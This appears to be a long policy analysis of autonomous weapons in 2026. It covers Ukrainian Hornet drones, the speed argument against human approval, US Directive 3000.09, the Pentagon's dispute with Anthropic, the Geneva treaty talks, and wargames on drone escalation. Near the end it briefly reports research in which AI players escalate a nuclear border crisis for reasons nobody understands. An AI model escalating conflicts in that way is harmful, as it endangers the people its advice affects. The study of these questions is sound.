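The Hornet matters more than any of these cases because Ukraine uses so many. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 in three months, and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. This doesn't establish who approved the targets. According to UNITED24 Media, the German newspaper BILD describes software that highlights vehicles and an operator who approves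 one before the drone strikes.

The Azov officer was more candid, saying that a drone could recognise and attack a target with no operator involved, but that his unit's policy was for a person to make the decision. If he is right, the unit already has the equipment to take the next step, and only its policy prevents it from doing so.

In July, the Russian drone designer Dmitry Kuzyakin said that the Hornet's makers had left the choice of target entirely to code (Feshchuk, 2026, *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet*). In October, he dismissed talk of "smart AI" in the drone and said that it ran preset algorithms for navigation and recognition (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли*). The two statements are compatible, since a preset algorithm can choose a target, but neither is evidence of what happened in a particular strike. Perennial Autonomy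 would not comment when journalists asked how the drone is piloted (Modern Ghana, *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*).

The autonomy of Russian drones is similarly uncertain. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that Russia's V2U could search for and select targets by itself, but it was describing an enemy's weapon. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators still had to determine the target before the drone could pursue it. After more than a dozen interviews, the outlet concluded that nobody yet had a weapon that did everything from navigation to attack without a pilot, although each capability was already in use.

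### More drones than people

Ukraine has a strong reason to want fewer people per drone. Its officers told Bondar that they aim to remove soldiers from direct combat because Russia has many more troops. The Azov officer said that AI lets his unit launch several drones at once.

But approving targets may take little of a force's time. If Ukraine used 10,000 Hornets over three months, it used about 109 a day. If an operator watched each one for two hours, that would take about 218 hours a day, or 27 people working eight-hour shifts. The real number would be higher, because attacks come in bursts and each unit needs its own operators, but it would still be a small part of an army of hundreds of thousands. As with the Reaper, most people in a drone unit do jobs other than choosing targets, so handing that choice to software would free few of them for other work.

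The main difficulty comes when many drones find targets at once. If 20 drones find vehicles within the same five minutes, one operator has 15 seconds for each. A commander can stagger the launches, add operators, or let the drones choose their own targets. So far, Ukraine has rarely had to make that choice for large groups. When CSIS published its study, Ukraine had tried swarms only in small experiments, and the later swarm attacks described above typically used three drones and three people.

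Terminal guidance does make it harder to return to manual flying, however. Soldiers can learn to use it in half an hour to a day, while manual flying takes much longer. A unit that trains most of its pilots this way will have few who can hit a moving lorry by hand, and would lose much of its strength if it had to switch the software off. But this reliance does not create a need to let software choose targets.

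### Would the side that waits for approval lose?

The argument from speed is that software can find a target and assess the situation almost instantly, so human approval becomes the slowest part of the attack. An enemy that doesn't wait for human approval can act many times while the other side is still deciding. The Cipher Brief adds that a reviewer who can't properly check a machine's work at that speed delays the attack without making it safer.

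In the strongest form of the argument, both sides might prefer to keep people in control, but each would have to worry that the other would give up human control in the middle of a war. By the time a force knew for certain that this had happened, it might have lost the units it needed to respond. The argument doesn't require the enemy to be reckless or to have more accurate software.

How much the delay from human approval matters depends on the engagement. Suppose two opposing artillery batteries detect each other at the same moment. The enemy's software fires after five seconds, and its shells take 40 seconds to land, so the other crew has 45 seconds to fire before it is hit. Approval prevents the crew from firing only if it takes longer than **the enemy's decision time plus the flight time of the enemy's weapon**.

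Firing late still gives the enemy more time to escape. If the crew takes 40 seconds, the enemy has 75 seconds after its own shot to drive away before the return fire lands, instead of the 40 it would have if both sides had fired at once. But that is a reason to speed up approval, which a force can often do by having an officer ready and agreeing beforehand what to shoot at.

The time available varies widely in other cases. The examples below assume a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour towards a lorry that is one kilometre away and travelling at 60 kilometres an hour. The long-range drone flies at 150.

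| Engagement | Time in which someone can decide | Effect of a 20-second approval |
|---|---|---|
| Missile approaching a ship, as in the earlier example | 6 seconds | The interceptor leaves too late |
| Lorry driving towards the drone | 22 seconds at most | It uses nearly all the time, though the drone may be able to circle back |
| Lorry driving away from the drone | 90 seconds at most | It uses less than a quarter of the time |
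| Refinery 1,250 km away | More than 8 hours of flight, after planning | Almost none |

The decision to attack the refinery takes much longer than the attack itself. The operator of a Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, told CSIS that he usually receives a target analysis and mission plan of 15 to 20 pages. Long-range routes can have more than 1,000 waypoints. In such an attack, saving a minute on approval would give a side no noticeable advantage.

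The speed argument is convincing for missile defence, where many forces gave up approving each shot long ago. It is much weaker for attacks on buildings, parked vehicles and supply roads, which make up a large part of both sides' drone campaigns. Many of the cases in between are also defensive. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, hopes to build sentry drones that would take off by themselves to ram small attack drones heading for a trench. Their targets would be machines, and an attack drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds, so soldiers in the trench would have good reason to give up approving each interception.

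The best figures in the Cipher Brief article are about hacking. It cites an industry tracker in which the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it fell below a day in 2026. At that pace, a slow human review of a software repair can be disastrous. But a force can usually undo a bad repair, unlike an attack on a bus. The article says that the argument is harder to apply to lethal force, and that most autonomous weapons don't yet have the test evidence to justify trusting them.

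### When review starts to look like delay

A military can also remove people from strike decisions when no battle requires it. A unit can easily count the lorries that escaped while an operator was deciding, but its results seldom include the buses an operator spared. If commanders judge human review by those results, it will seem to lose targets and bring no benefit, especially after a long period without a known mistake.

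There are signs of this pressure. Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine's authorities and defence companies are discussing whether to relax the ban on full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Human Rights Watch says a January 2026 Pentagon memo "apparently" dropped a requirement for human judgment. Andrew Hoskins, an Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that operators are almost always under pressure to defer to the machine.

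None of this shows a force removing human control because an earlier stage had gone well. Kokhanovskyy has an interest in looser rules, and talks can end without a change. The rules are also unclear. According to the same UNITED24 Media article, Defence Ministry rules prohibit fully autonomous operation, but Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the prohibition is an internal ministry instruction, which would be much easier to change quietly than a law.

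Some institutions resist further automation. Officers fear attacks on their own side, and the Azov officer said that his unit didn't want to rely too heavily on AI. Perennial Autonomy also makes the Bumblebee, a small drone whose software proposes targets for an operator to choose from. *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that the drone was "intentionally built to not be fully autonomous". If that restriction is part of the design, a commander who wants to remove the operator needs new software as well as a new order.

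### Forty years of automatic defences

Automating one task does not seem to make the next irresistible. In 1980, long before the war in Ukraine, the US Navy put into service the Phalanx gun, which could detect, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. Patriot followed later that decade. Ships and bases in many countries now have similar defences, but attack weapons that choose their own targets have remained rare.

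A few weapons have been able to search for their own targets, and the US Navy was able to give one up. Harpy, which seeks out radars, has existed since the early 1990s. In the 1980s, the Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile that could fly a search pattern and attack a ship it found. The Navy withdrew that missile in the 1990s, after the Soviet fleet was no longer its main concern.

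Militaries have also tightened control after accidents, as when the Air Force took over the authority to fire Patriot missiles in 2003 and kept it for years.

This history is good evidence that one step towards automation doesn't automatically lead to the next, but it has two weaknesses. For most of those decades, software could recognise a radar signal or a large ship at sea but not a lorry on a crowded road. Armies may have kept people in charge of most attacks because they had no alternative, and Bondar still gives immature technology as the main reason full autonomy hadn't reached the battlefield. Forces also risked fairly little by refusing automation. The Soviet fleet was no longer a threat when the Navy gave up its missile, and American forces were winning easily when they restricted Patriot, so these decisions are little evidence of what a force would do if it were losing.

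### Which mechanisms are documented?

Jamming is the best documented of the four. It led both armies to adopt terminal guidance, but they can also protect the operator's connection with fibre-optic cable or satellite links. The claim that jamming leads to machines choosing their own targets rests mainly on drones' reported capabilities and one unconfirmed test.

Some missile defences fire without human approval because they have to react so quickly. That speed will also remove approval from attacks is still a prediction, and it is doubtful when the target is a building or a parked vehicle. Ukraine is short of soldiers, but nobody has published figures showing that a smaller share of attacks gets human approval as operators receive more drones.

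The institutional mechanism is also mostly inferred, and it would be the hardest to detect from outside. A unit whose operators no longer approved targets could keep using the same drones against the same roads, and its videos might look no different. Investigators would need the approval logs, including how long each decision took and how many proposed targets the operators rejected.

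## What do the rules require, and have they held?

Commanders can loosen human control without changing any machines, and written rules are supposed to stop them from doing it quietly. The United States has the most detailed rules, and they came under heavy pressure in 2026. Based on the public record, the main American policy appears to be still in force. But it never required a person to approve each attack, and some of the offices that apply it are short of staff.

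### What Directive 3000.09 demands

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 revision lengthened it from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits.

The directive's general standard is that weapons must allow appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires the Department of Defense to test each weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, until there is "sufficient confidence" that it works as expected. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.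 That might have helped the Patriot director who ordered his launchers to ready in 2003. After a weapon is fielded, the services must watch for changes in it or its surroundings that call for new tests.

The directive gives no figure for sufficient confidence. The Pentagon's research chief is supposed to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the text alone doesn't rule out a threshold of 30 trials without a failure. A system that met that threshold could still fail as often as one time in ten.

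Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary, the vice chairman and the acquisition chief must all approve it. The first review covers the design and test plans, and the second covers the test results and the crews' training. Each also requires a legal review.

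Many weapons are exempt. The table applies the directive to the launcher-hunting drone used as an example earlier, and to some defensive guns.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| A drone with no autonomous mode attacks launchers that an operator selected | No |
| The drone selects launchers while an operator watches and can stop it | Yes, twice |
| The drone selects launchers and nobody can intervene | Yes, twice |
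| A supervised gun shoots down a salvo of rockets aimed at a crewed base | No |
| A supervised gun shoots down missiles aimed at an uncrewed boat | No |
| A supervised gun selects and shoots people approaching the base | Yes, twice |

Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jammers, are exempt too.

The first review comes at a sensible point for a force automating in steps, before engineers formally develop an attack drone that selects its own targets. The rule for the next step is weaker. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The list doesn't include removing the supervisor, which might count as a change of algorithm or mission, but someone in the Pentagon would have to decide that. The rule is clearer for exempt defensive guns, which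 lose their exemption if nobody supervises them.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The weapon would still have to meet the testing and human-judgment requirements, but the three officials would not have to confirm that it did.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, which seems to leave out Maven, the software that users reportedly trusted to catch outdated intelligence before the Minab school strike. CSIS wants to close this gap by treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

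### "Always in the loop"

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not require a person in the loop when the military uses autonomous functions. It sets out how to get approval for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, a procedure that would be pointless if a person had to approve every attack. Yet a Pentagon official told NOTUS in June that, under the directive, there has always been a person in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

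Another official gave Bloomberg a more careful version, which NDTV carried. The official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", without saying which decisions are critical, and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Patriot can select and strike targets in its automatic mode, so the second claim is true only if Patriot's software doesn't count as AI.

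### The January memo

On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* as a memo from Hegseth to senior leaders. According to Human Rights Watch, this memo "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement.

The memo emphasised speed and left out one of the phrases in Directive 3000.09, but that omission alone did not cancel the directive, and later events suggest it is still in force. In June, the president ordered an update to the directive, a Pentagon official cited it as current policy, and Bloomberg described its human-judgment standard as still in effect.

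The memo could also weaken the standard by making its requirements easier to waive. It created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. On a plain reading, the board could waive the testing rules and reviews in Directive 3000.09, because the directive is department policy, not statute. The board would not need to show the urgent military need that the directive's own waiver requires.

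The software vendor Carahsoft's summary, *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, notes that the memo also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. This requirement led to an argument with a supplier.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude AI models for the Pentagon's classified networks but refused to let the Pentagon use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company wanted people to make the final decision to use force.

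On 27 February, Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". He quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which agreed to any lawful use. An appeals court has since upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

American policy allows fully autonomous weapons that pass review, so Anthropic was asking for a stricter limit than the government's. The Pentagon reasonably objected that nobody elected Anthropic, and that a supplier that can forbid one use might forbid another in the middle of a war. The war with Iran began the day after Hegseth's order, and Claude reportedly helped with 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, so the military already depended on it heavily.

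But a manufacturer that thinks its product is unfit for a purpose has good reason to say so, and it may know the product's weaknesses better than the buyer does. Tests could also help settle whether the technology is reliable enough. Whether a person should always make the final decision is a political question, and a company's contract is a poor place to answer it.

### The April targeting doctrine

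In the targeting doctrine it revised in April, the Pentagon raises the possibility of going beyond AI that acts while people monitor it. It writes, in a passage quoted by Bloomberg, that the speed of future warfare and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems."

The passage comes from a chapter about the future and doesn't approve any weapon. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but doesn't supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the changes came from several years of exercises, wargames and forecasts.

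Still, the passage gives speed and competition as the reasons for removing people, whereas under a staged programme the reason would be evidence that the machines perform well enough. The change is also hard for outsiders to follow, because the Pentagon hasn't released the doctrine, even though it isn't classified. The only public version dates from 2018.

### A new directive in 90 days

On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers national-security AI. It gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon must then review every year. It also requires agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

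The memorandum still requires testing, and AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It also criticises America's competitors for paying little regard to human oversight. But it never mentions appropriate levels of human judgment, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to having a person on the loop than in the loop. It seems a revised directive could keep the existing standard or move towards this one and still fit the memorandum. Some of the policy will be secret, because the memorandum calls for a classified annex.

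Trump also took the Pentagon's side against suppliers like Anthropic. Under the memorandum, agencies must make sure no company can block the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. So suppliers' terms of use are unlikely to limit American autonomous weapons.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week later. He thought 90 days might be too short to study the risks, and that weaker reviews could lead to attacks on American troops or civilians. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing people in a country that hosts American forces, so that the host restricts or ends access to its bases and airspace. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June, including whether the Pentagon's autonomous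 warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He had not heard back when NOTUS spoke to him, about a week after he sent the letter.

Michael Horowitz, who ran the aircraft-identification experiments described earlier and worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the update. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons but also wanted Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. Just Security argues that the directive's definitions need updating but not an overhaul.

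The new directive was due on 3 September. It had not appeared by the end of that month, according to a Washington Post report summarised in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»* (2026), and no public report of its release has emerged since. A quiet revision is still possible, since the April doctrine stayed out of the news for about two months.

### What the Senate committee wants in law

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would turn much of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) lists its main provisions. The Pentagon would have to ensure appropriate levels of human judgment, and the existing review process would become a legal duty. The bill would also require:

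- a way for human operators to supervise a weapon, intervene and end an attack
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

Taken literally, the first two requirements would be stricter than the directive. Nobody can supervise or take manual control of a radar-hunting drone that is out of radio contact. The committee might accept a timer that disarms the warhead, but the wording, as summarised by the Arms Control Association, suggests that a person is required. The committee probably did not mean to prohibit every such weapon, because it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous technology.

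Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, added wording to the defense bill about "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, write that the wording would effectively override Trump's memorandum by keeping people in the decision to kill. That claim seems too strong, because responsibility doesn't require control over each attack, and neither the bill nor the directive defines appropriate human judgment.

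More importantly, the bill would make the reviews statutory. The Barrier Removal Board can waive only non-statutory requirements, and a defence secretary can't rewrite a law in 90 days. The bill would also prohibit using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

All of this is a committee's draft. Before it becomes law, the full Senate has to pass it, the Senate and House have to agree on a final text, and the president has to sign it. Kelly himself voted against the bill in committee, citing its $1.15 trillion cost and a lack of transparency.

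### Who applies the rules?

On 14 October, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials working on the ten projects told the auditors that their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

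The sample was only ten projects, some of them at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the guidelines. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. But Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy. UA.News' *GAO*, which relays a Defense News report, says that 29 of the strategy's 64 planned actions were unfinished in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025.

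The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February. The Pentagon agreed that it should address the shortage, but officials did not expect to fill the posts during a reorganisation.

Weapons testing may lose resources as well. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office of the director of operational test and evaluation by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Directive 3000.09 makes that office responsible for standards of realistic testing, and the Senate bill would give it more to do. Having too few people to run the tests can weaken a testing rule even if its wording stays the same.

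### Britain's standard

Britain's promise of "context-appropriate human involvement" has much the same weakness as the American standard. The phrase could mean that an officer approves every strike in a city, or sets the limits for a missile defence system hours before it fires.

Weak, second-hand evidence suggests that Britain may loosen its approach. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* (2026), a Russian news item about the Pentagon, ends with one line about a Financial Times report that Britain may let AI choose targets in war. Even if the report is right, Britain might not have to change the wording of its policy, because an officer who sets a weapon's limits in advance could count as involved.

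### The treaty talks

International rules are less developed. Countries have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block them. A group of experts had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2026), so countries could work on the rules without agreeing on whether they would be binding.

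The experts' last session finished in the early hours of 5 September. Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that 128 countries agreed to the text. The text affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and it includes restrictions on weapons that can't comply.

The text had been stronger a day earlier. A majority of countries at the meeting supported the draft, but the United States and Russia proposed late changes and deletions, according to two diplomatic sources cited by Le Poidevin. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethics, and to the design and development of weapons. According to RTVI's summary of a Washington Post report, people familiar with the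 closed session told the Post that American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement for a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike. They said the amendments came too fast for small delegations to follow. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions.

Several of the deleted words describe standards the United States already sets for itself in Directive 3000.09, which calls for reliable, traceable AI and for technology that the relevant personnel can explain. The United States can revise or waive its own directive, so it may object less to these standards than to being bound by them.

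The treaty's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), nearly 100 countries wanted legally binding rules quickly, and the International Committee of the Red Cross wanted them drafted within a year. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed. The conference gave countries two more years to work on proposals and left open whether the rules would be legally binding.

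Binding rules had gained support during the year. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 countries in favour of negotiating them. But majority support can't overcome the consensus rule, and the countries that build the weapons are the hardest to persuade. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that China, Israel, Russia and the United States had also refused to sign a joint declaration at a separate summit on military AI in Spain. It quotes Horowitz's warning that treaty talks could become "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

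### Which rules could enforce a staged approach?

A rule can keep a force to its stages of automation only if someone can tell when the force breaks it and the people it restrains can't easily set it aside.

| Rule | What an inspector could check | Who could set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Very little, because nobody has defined "appropriate" | The Pentagon, by revising the directive |
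| Realistic testing | Test plans, results and the decoys used | The Pentagon, and possibly the Barrier Removal Board |
| Two senior reviews | Who approved the weapon, and on what evidence | The deputy secretary in urgent cases, and possibly the board |
| The Senate bill's target records and incident repository, if enacted | Target choices, failures and near misses | Congress |
| Context-appropriate human involvement | Very little | The British government |
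| The September text from Geneva | Very little, without the deleted requirements | Any country, because the text isn't binding |

The testing rules and the reviews are the parts of the directive that could enforce a staged approach. They set conditions for developing and fielding a weapon, and reviewers can refuse to approve it. The human-judgment standard mostly describes what a good programme would achieve.

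Such a programme needs rules for returning control to people when the machine fails, and even the stronger rules lack them. Suppose the launcher-hunting drone passes both reviews and destroys a bus in its second month. The directive provides for new tests if the drone or its surroundings have changed, but it does not require a person to resume approving targets after one wrongful attack, or even five. It also does not require the force to keep crews who could do that job. The Senate bill's incident repository would at least record the attack, which would help provide the count of failures that a stop rule needs.

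### Flexible standards or fixed limits?

One argument for flexible rules is that weapons vary. A rule strict enough for a drone over a city would leave a ship defenceless against a missile 30 seconds away. Another is that technology changes quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be outdated six months after it is written, and Horowitz says that he and his colleagues wrote the 2023 directive so that it could adapt to new technology. A fixed requirement for human approval can also give false comfort, since people approved the strike on the school in Minab.

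Supporters of fixed limits worry that the officials who interpret a flexible standard are usually the ones who want the weapon, and that they may have to decide during a war. The events of 2026 make this worry more convincing. Within six months, the Pentagon created a board that can waive its own requirements and blacklisted a supplier that insisted on a limit, and the president ordered a new directive with a 90-day deadline. None of this removed the human-judgment standard, but the standard is so vague that it could remain in place through almost any change in practice.

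Flexible rules are easier to defend for the amount of human control than for procedure. A ship's captain and a drone unit over a town need different rules about who approves a shot, but the same duties to test the software, record its decisions and report its errors can apply to both. Congress could fix those duties in law and still let the degree of control vary. It could also require human approval for attacks on people and buildings away from close combat, where there is usually time to ask, without slowing missile defences.

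## Which risks depend on how many people a force still needs?

Two dangers depend on how many people a force needs in order to fight. Rules about human control govern who decides on an attack, so these dangers would remain even if an officer approved every shot. First, a government that risks fewer of its soldiers may find it easier to use force abroad. Second, a leader who needs fewer soldiers to seize power at home has fewer people who could refuse to help him.

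### More clashes, but smaller ones?

A president who sends a crewed aircraft along a hostile coast risks the pilot being killed, or captured and shown on television. Sending a drone removes that risk. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg cites research in which American presidents, officials and members of the public were more willing to support using drones than crewed aircraft.

A government can also more easily decide not to retaliate when the other side shoots down its drone, because no pilot was aboard. Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones therefore make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. The MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes his phrase for this, "new rungs on the escalation ladder".

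The two effects oppose each other, so the total risk of war could rise or fall. Suppose two rivals have four clashes a year between crewed aircraft, and each clash has a 5 percent chance of starting a war. The chance of war that year is about 18 percent. If drones cut the chance per clash to 1 percent, it would take about 20 clashes a year to bring the risk back to 18 percent. Nobody knows the real values for any pair of countries.

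### Seven wargames about one shootdown

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two cases differed in more than whether the aircraft had a crew, so Lin-Greenberg (2022) set up a more controlled comparison in *Wargame of Drones*.

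He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams, each of which played a planning staff at an American air operations centre. In the scenario, the fictional country of Katunia had used a missile to shoot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died. Everything else was the same, and each team had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

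| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Would send forces to recover wreckage or remains | 1, if it was easy | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Seven teams is a very small sample, and Lin-Greenberg makes no statistical claim from it. But if three of the seven would have recommended strikes whichever aircraft they lost, the chance that those three would be the same three that lost crewed aircraft is 1 in 35. The teams' discussions also fit the result. Players who had lost a drone made jokes, and one team agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off."

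The teams that lost drones still proposed sanctions, fighter escorts and shows of force, and one threatened to strike if it lost another drone. Most of these teams worried about their country's reputation, though Lin-Greenberg had expected them to worry little.

The games can't separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of four deaths. A follow-up survey of 158 US military officers separated the two by varying whether the pilot died, was captured or was rescued. Officers favoured a stronger response to losing a crewed aircraft than to losing a drone, even when the pilot survived.

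All the players were connected with the American military, and nobody played Katunia, so no opponent could answer their moves. An elected leader might respond differently to public anger. The Predator was also old and fairly cheap, at about $4 million, and one player made light of losing it. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken as losses mount, and to weaken sooner in a country with few drones. In another of his wargames, players were more likely to shoot at a rival's drones than at its crewed aircraft.

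Leaders can also hold back after people die. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969, killing 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region, but President Nixon decided against a strike. All three of Lin-Greenberg's teams chose to use force after four deaths, so his games may overstate how often a real government would do so.

### The strike Trump called off

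On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets that night and then cancelled them. He said he did so ten minutes beforehand, after a general told him that about 150 people would die, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. "We had nobody in the drone," he said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference." The United States carried out a cyberattack on Iran instead.

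The World's *ladder theory part i* (2022) concludes that the war did not spread because the aircraft was a drone. The case supports Lin-Greenberg, but less strongly than that conclusion suggests, because the strikes were minutes away by the president's own account. His reason for calling them off also depended on the Iranians who would have died, so it would not have applied to a strike on an unattended radar or another drone. If both sides replace people with machines, each may find it easier to retaliate against the other's machines.

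In a more recent case, in March 2023, a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States protested and published video of the encounter, but did not retaliate with force.

This restraint does not protect a country whose drone kills someone. In January 2024, a drone launched by an Iran-backed militia killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. The United States responded to the deaths by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, even though the attacking drone had no one aboard.

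### When machines respond first

Lin-Greenberg's players had half an hour to choose restraint, but people may not have that long when a force's machines return fire by themselves. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, drew partly on a wargame in which the speed of AI and autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

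If two navies both set their drone boats to answer fire within two seconds, one mistaken shot could lead to 20 more in 40 seconds, before either captain had contacted headquarters. Losing a few drone boats might not matter much, but by then one of the boats could have hit a crewed ship.

The two sets of wargames are compatible, because a government that loses a drone can choose not to respond, and automatic return fire can remove that choice. RAND calls its study exploratory, and one wargame can show that such escalation is possible, but not how likely it is or how much of it came from the machines rather than the players.

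RAND also found that crewed systems may be better than uncrewed ones at deterring an attack. One likely reason is that soldiers stationed in an allied country act as a tripwire, since an enemy who kills them can expect their government to respond. By the logic of Lin-Greenberg's games, a base full of drones is a weaker tripwire. Yet RAND found that allies and rivals may not see the replacement of crewed systems as a sign of weaker commitment. A single game is too little evidence to settle this point.

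More recent experiments have used AI players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had them take both sides of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries. They say nobody yet knows why AI players escalate. Their work is more relevant to software that advises commanders than to drones, but a force that used such advice would have another source of escalation it could not explain.

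### An order or a fault?

When a crewed ship opens fire, its opponent can usually assume that the captain meant to fire. A shot from an uncrewed boat has more possible explanations. An officer may have ordered the shot, or set the boat to fire at anything that came within a kilometre. The software may have mistaken a fishing boat for a threat, or a third country may have hacked the uncrewed boat.

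The opponent has to guess whether its rival has decided to attack. Suppose that before the shot it thought the chance was 10 percent, and that a rival who had decided to attack would fire such a shot 80 percent of the time. If the rival had not decided to attack, a crewed boat might still fire by mistake 1 percent of the time, and an uncrewed one 10 percent.

| Who fired | Chance that the rival has decided to attack |
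|---|---|
| Crewed boat | 90% |
| Uncrewed boat | 47% |

Doubt about whether an attack was intended can prevent a war over an accident. It also makes it easier for a government to attack on purpose and blame the software, and the other side may dismiss a deliberate warning shot as a fault. Underwater drones add to the doubt because the victim may not even know whose they are. The Atlantic Council lists being "less attributable" than crewed submersibles among their attractions in its account of a wargame called Aquatic Tiger.

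In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland called the incursion deliberate. Russia said it had not planned to hit targets there, Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course, and Trump said it could have been a mistake. Russia's intent would have been much harder to dispute if a formation of 20 crewed bombers had entered Poland.

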